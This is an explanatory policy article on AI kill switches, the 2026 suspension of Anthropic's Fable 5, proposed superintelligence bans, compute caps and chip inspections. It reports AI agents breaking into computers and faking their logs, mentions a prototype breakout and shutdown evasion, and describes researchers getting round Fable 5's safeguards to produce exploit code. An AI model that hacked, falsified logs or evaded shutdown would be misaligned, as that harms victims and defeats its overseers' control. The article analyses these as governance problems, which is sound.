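The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would create the danger it is meant to prevent. The concern has some merit, because an intruder who gained control of the switch could turn off a service that hospitals or power companies depend on. The AI Kill Switch bill directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and lists milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs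 to be passed this year* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office in August, quotes him urging Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year.

#### Britain's data centres

A British proposal would target data centres rather than the developer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Sobel says in *Alex Sobel's amendment* that regulations "may confer" on a minister the power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency". The minister would have this power only if the government wrote regulations granting it.

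ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* counts more than ten MPs from several parties as supporters. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists three amendments that the House of Commons voted on during the bill's final stages there, and Sobel's amendment isn't among them. By late August the bill was in the House of Lords.

Unlike a duty on developers, switching off a data centre could stop a stolen model, provided somebody knew which building it was running in. It would do nothing about copies abroad. The same building might also run a hospital's appointment system, so the clause's power to switch off a single AI system would be more useful.

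### Nineteen days without Fable 5

By then, the United States had interrupted a frontier AI service, without a kill switch law. Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the letter had not ordered.

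According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply, and Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal charges. Both models were offline within hours.

Excluding only foreigners would have been harder than cutting off everyone, because Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or an agent that their employer has connected to it.

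#### What the government was worried about

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

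On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models.

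This was a good test of whether a state can quickly cut customers off from a hosted model, but not of whether anyone can stop a model that is out of control. Nobody had claimed that Fable 5 was acting on its own, its developer obeyed the order, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. The order also didn't bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally.

#### Was access an export?

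The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a specific company now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question is a "release" of technology, because the user sees only the answer, not the weights. The government could respond that foreign companies can train their own models on enough of those answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code isn't an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries,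 such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible, since some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. He is more troubled that the letter set no standard. He also notes that controls on the weights could exclude the foreign researchers needed to repair the model. On 23 June, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models sued to overturn the order, and the government withdrew it a week later.

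#### Objections to the process

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House then asked 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, including whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access.

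Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order at a hearing in July. He testified that other departments hadn't reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. An unnamed official had earlier called the order a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

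The way the controls ended raised the same concerns. Spencer Fane reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but did not say what would count as either. The businesses that relied on the models were not warned or consulted.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government publish its criteria, make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm before it acts, and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the controls lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have challenged it.

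The AI Kill Switch Act has a faster appeals process. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and an answer would be due within five days. The model would stay off in the meantime, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. But the act probably wouldn't have covered the Fable 5 case, because the Amazon researchers were testing the safeguards and the model hadn't done anything by itself. Officials could keep using export controls in such cases unless Congress also limited their use.

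Fair procedure takes time, and there may be little of it when a model is dangerous. Brokers largely avoid this conflict by agreeing the limit in advance. Anthropic is trying to draft a similar standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate each way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would have scored low on the first of these. Unlike a broker's $50 million limit, the scores would still depend on judgement, and the companies drafting the standard sell the models it would apply to. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government's own testing centre assess the danger, and that the export control bureau be allowed to restrict a model only if the centre has put its finding in writing.

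## Could a licence, a cap or a ban on the most powerful AI be enforced?

The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained it and put it on sale. Some legislators want the government to decide earlier, before a company releases such a model or even starts to build it. A licence would require the company to get permission first, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. A cap would limit something measurable, usually the computation used in training. A ban would forbid a kind of system, however careful its developer was.

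In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. Both bills also restrict less capable systems, because a regulator would struggle to enforce a ban on something that doesn't exist yet and that people might not recognise if it were built.

### Asking permission first

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would introduce a licence for advanced AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced model, and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the department could also order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect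 it from the internet.

An authority can easily catch a company that sells a model without permission, because a service with millions of customers is hard to hide, but catching a company that trains a model for its own use is much harder. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face, so a licence required only at release would not have prevented that breakout. A duty to file plans before development would help more, but only with companies that comply. To find the others, the authority would need to know who is using large numbers of chips.

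Licensing also takes time. At the rate METR reports, AI models' time horizon would roughly triple during a six-month review. A company that waited could fall that far behind a foreign rival that didn't, unless the department did most of its checking while the model was still in training.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* casts doubt on Washington's ability to regulate AI competently, citing the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, though it concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its second objection, that politicians would misuse the agency, is more serious. A department that must approve every advanced model could delay one company's product and rush another's through. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but approval will always involve some judgement.

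In Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### Counting operations

A cap needs less judgement because the regulator only has to count operations. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights (also called parameters) by the number of words or pieces of words in the training data, then by six. The six is there because, for each piece of text, each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four when the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights.

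A model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) and 20 trillion pieces of text (2 × 10¹³) therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is just above the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If better methods then made training four times as efficient, a company could build an equally capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and those laws would not cover it. The model would still be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a second fourfold improvement would reduce the operations needed to 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold too.

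Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed to match the model would fall to a quarter in 16 months and below the EU's threshold in under two and a half years.

A legislature can let officials lower the threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ operations and would have the new department adjust the figure every year. But a lower threshold still doesn't count the computation a model does each time someone uses it.

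Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, tried to deal with that problem in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by proposing a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training a system and a second cap of 10²⁰ operations per second on running it. The second cap limits how much a system can do in an hour, but a user could still leave it running for a month.

Sanders had already proposed a cruder cap in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Construction is visible, so the rule would be easy to police. But companies could still train larger models in their existing data centres, and would get more out of the same chips as methods improved.

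### What the British bill would forbid

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the data centre shutdown clause, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI had written the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The definition in the September bill, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches the one in the May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". Both versions also restrict the precursors of superintelligence, create new crimes and require the government to seek a treaty. The May draft sets out in detail how this would work.

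It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition depends on what the system could do to the state, so nobody has to compare the system's intelligence with a person's.

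Anyone who intentionally tried to develop a superintelligence would commit a crime. So would anyone who acted with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one or helping someone else to. Both would be crimes even if nobody had built a superintelligence. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was substantial and that the person either didn't properly consider it or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

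The draft makes recklessness easier to prove by listing four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improves one of these skills, the court would presume a substantial risk. The Home Secretary would also prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data. Ignoring a relevant precaution would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

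Another offence could apply to work companies already do. The draft makes it a crime to pursue AI systems that carry out AI research to a substantial extent, using aims or methods that no person approved in advance at each stage. If researchers at London-based Google DeepMind rely on AI as Anthropic's do, they might have to change how they work within three months of the bill becoming law.

#### How officials would find out

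The government would designate the main suppliers of AI computing power. Each would have to record who uses its chips, how much computing power they use and, as far as it knows, why. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without the company watching. The company couldn't keep a copy of the test either, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass.

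Regulators might learn more from employees than from the registers. The draft treats anyone who takes part in an offence as having committed it, but offers immunity to people who report one in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent it. To train a frontier model secretly, many people would have to stay silent, and each could go to prison for taking part.

The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £40 billion, that means up to £4 billion, plus about £5.5 million a day. The court would normally also order the model, its training data and the hardware involved to be destroyed.

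### A company that looks for security flaws

Suppose a company in Manchester sells a model that searches hospitals' software for security flaws so that the hospitals can fix them. The model finds 40 of 100 flaws in a test, and the company wants to train it to find 70.

The draft restricts skill at gaining unauthorised access but not at finding flaws. However, the surest way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it, and a model that gets better at finding flaws will probably get better at breaking in too. The draft covers this by requiring precautions for abilities that are likely to carry over to a precursor skill. If the model became meaningfully better at breaking in, the court would presume a substantial risk. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had followed the precautions and that a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

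The company's position would be much worse if it had deliberately trained the model to break into copies of hospital systems. Under the draft, any work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, and a good purpose is no defence. In theory, the directors could go to prison for life for building a better tool to protect hospitals. Having a person approve every break-in might not help, because the draft's test is what the system can do alone.

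Prosecutors would probably not bring such a case, and if they did, the court would take the company's precautions into account when sentencing. Still, few investors would fund a company that depended on prosecutors' restraint. Legislators could exempt security testing that the system's owner has authorised. They would then have to require strong protection for the model's weights, because a thief could use the same model to attack the hospitals.

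### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it about three weeks later, with a narrower definition of the AI it covers. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably described models already on sale. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the later version covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

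The new wording still doesn't specify which humans to compare the AI with. A model might outperform the average adult in most domains long before it outperforms the best specialists.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Taken literally, the ban could cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' computers and faked some of their logs.

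The bill would impose a pause before any licences were available. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations until the new department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving some posts empty. The ban on modifying models could also prevent developers from fixing dangerous behaviour, so the bill would need a clear exception for safety repairs.

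| | British bill, May draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | Exceeds people in most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Controls on less capable AI | Precautions against improving four skills; ban on automating AI research | Pause, then licences, above 10²⁵ operations; ban on dangerous characteristics |
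| Maximum penalty for individuals | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison |
| Penalties for companies | Up to 10% of turnover or £18 million; destruction of the model | Loss of authorisation, forfeiture of assets, forced closure |
| Development abroad | Duty to seek a treaty | Duty to seek treaties; export controls |

Sanders and Casar call the forced closure of a company the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. HK01 reports that employees who don't make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry instead of prison.

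When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of both houses in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to take up the pause and the ban on their first day. But bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he uses the word for AI in general.

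### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares the situation with the first test of an atomic bomb in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Some scientists involved in that test had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. By contrast, Browne writes, leading AI scientists now warn that nobody has a way to control machines more intelligent than people.

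Browne also thinks that every government should be able to agree on a ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Aguirre argues similarly in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. This is persuasive if control is impossible, but a government that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so of dominating its rivals, may take the risk.

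Supporters point to earlier bans that worked. In a House of Lords debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, members cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the rule that scientists may not grow human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee proposed the 14-day rule in 1984, when nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for anywhere near that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos almost to the limit and then stopped.

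The 14-day limit on growing embryos shows that a rule can hold even if legislators set it decades before it matters. But this rule was unusually easy to apply because it only required counting days, and nobody has an equivalent measure for superintelligence. There was also little commercial reward for growing embryos past the limit.

#### Will anyone know when a system crosses the line?

To prove that a model can defeat Britain's armed forces, someone would have to run a test that no responsible person would run, or wait for it to happen. The draft doesn't depend on this proof, because it punishes recklessness and regulates the precursor skills. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the precursor rules. These apply mainly according to whether a skill has improved "materially", which the draft leaves to the judgement of experts.

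The British definition may also be too broad. A model that is very good at hacking could steal secrets from the intelligence services, which would damage national security by circumventing one of the listed authorities. The draft would arguably class such a model as a superintelligence even if it could do little else.

#### What would be lost?

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the ban a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Aguirre argues in more detail that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that people can get most of the benefits from systems that lack at least one of these.

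A model that predicts the shapes of proteins fits this description, since it is very good at one task and does nothing on its own. The company in Manchester is a harder case. Its customers want a model that works without supervision, and the draft restricts the skill that makes the model useful. A ban would therefore do little harm in some fields but a lot in cybersecurity, where hospitals need good defences against attackers who ignore the law.

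#### What about everyone else?

The British draft covers work only if a substantial part of it happens in the United Kingdom, so a company could avoid the ban by moving its staff and computers abroad. According to Mondaq (2026), the British government made a similar point about kill switches, telling the BBC that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

Browne says Britain should act at home first and then build a coalition. Sobel wants the government to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. A British ban would give the government a position to negotiate from, but would hardly slow developers down by itself. An American ban would slow them much more, because most of the leading developers are American. Casar acknowledges, however, that some people in the industry reject a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

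The British government does not support Sobel's bill. It said a ban isn't the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to reconsider (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The second reading was scheduled for 13 November, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further.

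### What chips reveal and what they hide

Large training runs are hard to hide. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 35,000 of them running for 100 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would use around 50 megawatts, as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Inspectors can look for a site of that size in satellite images, electricity contracts and the sales records of the few companies that make such chips.

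Inspectors can't tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing, because training a new model and answering customers' questions both use electricity and produce heat. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would later give a record of its training to inspectors, who would rerun parts of it to check that it produced those snapshots.

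Enforcement could work without checking every chip. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a company secretly uses 35,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, they have a 97% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run.

But a random sample can include only chips that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for four training runs of this size at once.

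Better methods also reduce the chips and power that a secret training run needs. After the fourfold improvement, it would need fewer than 9,000 chips and about 12 megawatts of power, and a developer could spread the chips over several sites. Researchers have already trained smaller models on computers in different countries connected by the internet.

Copying a finished model is even harder to detect. At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it. If somebody ran a stolen copy on 16 of the country's million chips, inspectors who sampled 100 chips would have about a one-in-600 chance of picking one of those 16. A cap on training can therefore slow the creation of new models, but it does little to stop existing ones from spreading.

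### One proposed treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable until people know how to proceed safely.

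It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the run in the example, and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities where inspectors could check their use. The chip limit is so low because small clusters can be combined. A single cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 100 hidden clusters of that size working together would need less than three weeks.

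The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because each improvement lets people do more below the cap. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher with a good idea may need only a laptop and some modest experiments, rather than a data centre and its power supply. To enforce it, Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The ban would also make it a crime to share some kinds of knowledge, which many countries would find hard to accept.

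States that sign a treaty can agree to inspections, but those terms don't bind states that never signed. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force to stop someone from building a superintelligence. But bombing a non-member's data centre would normally violate the UN Charter's ban on force, since training a model is not an armed attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far inspections depend on politics. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, called a challenge inspection, a term ControlAI's draft reuses. In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded one, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

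#### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are not close to a treaty of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful after a breakout, if one government needs to tell the other quickly that an attack was an accident.

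Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

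None of this limits what either country may train, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect anything. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be a more realistic next step than a ban, because the two governments could practise inspections on a few data centres before either had to give anything up.

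### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can choose to wait even without a law or a treaty. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

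The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

The estimate of two or three days comes from a model of AI progress, so the figure is uncertain, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and no other company has to wait. Casar objects to relying on voluntary commitments at all, since companies in other industries don't get to set their own limits based on how much risk they are willing to take. A rule that delayed every frontier developer by six weeks would probably slow progress by more than two or three days, though companies would continue their smaller experiments unless the rule covered those too.

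The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make the new model's weights harder to steal.
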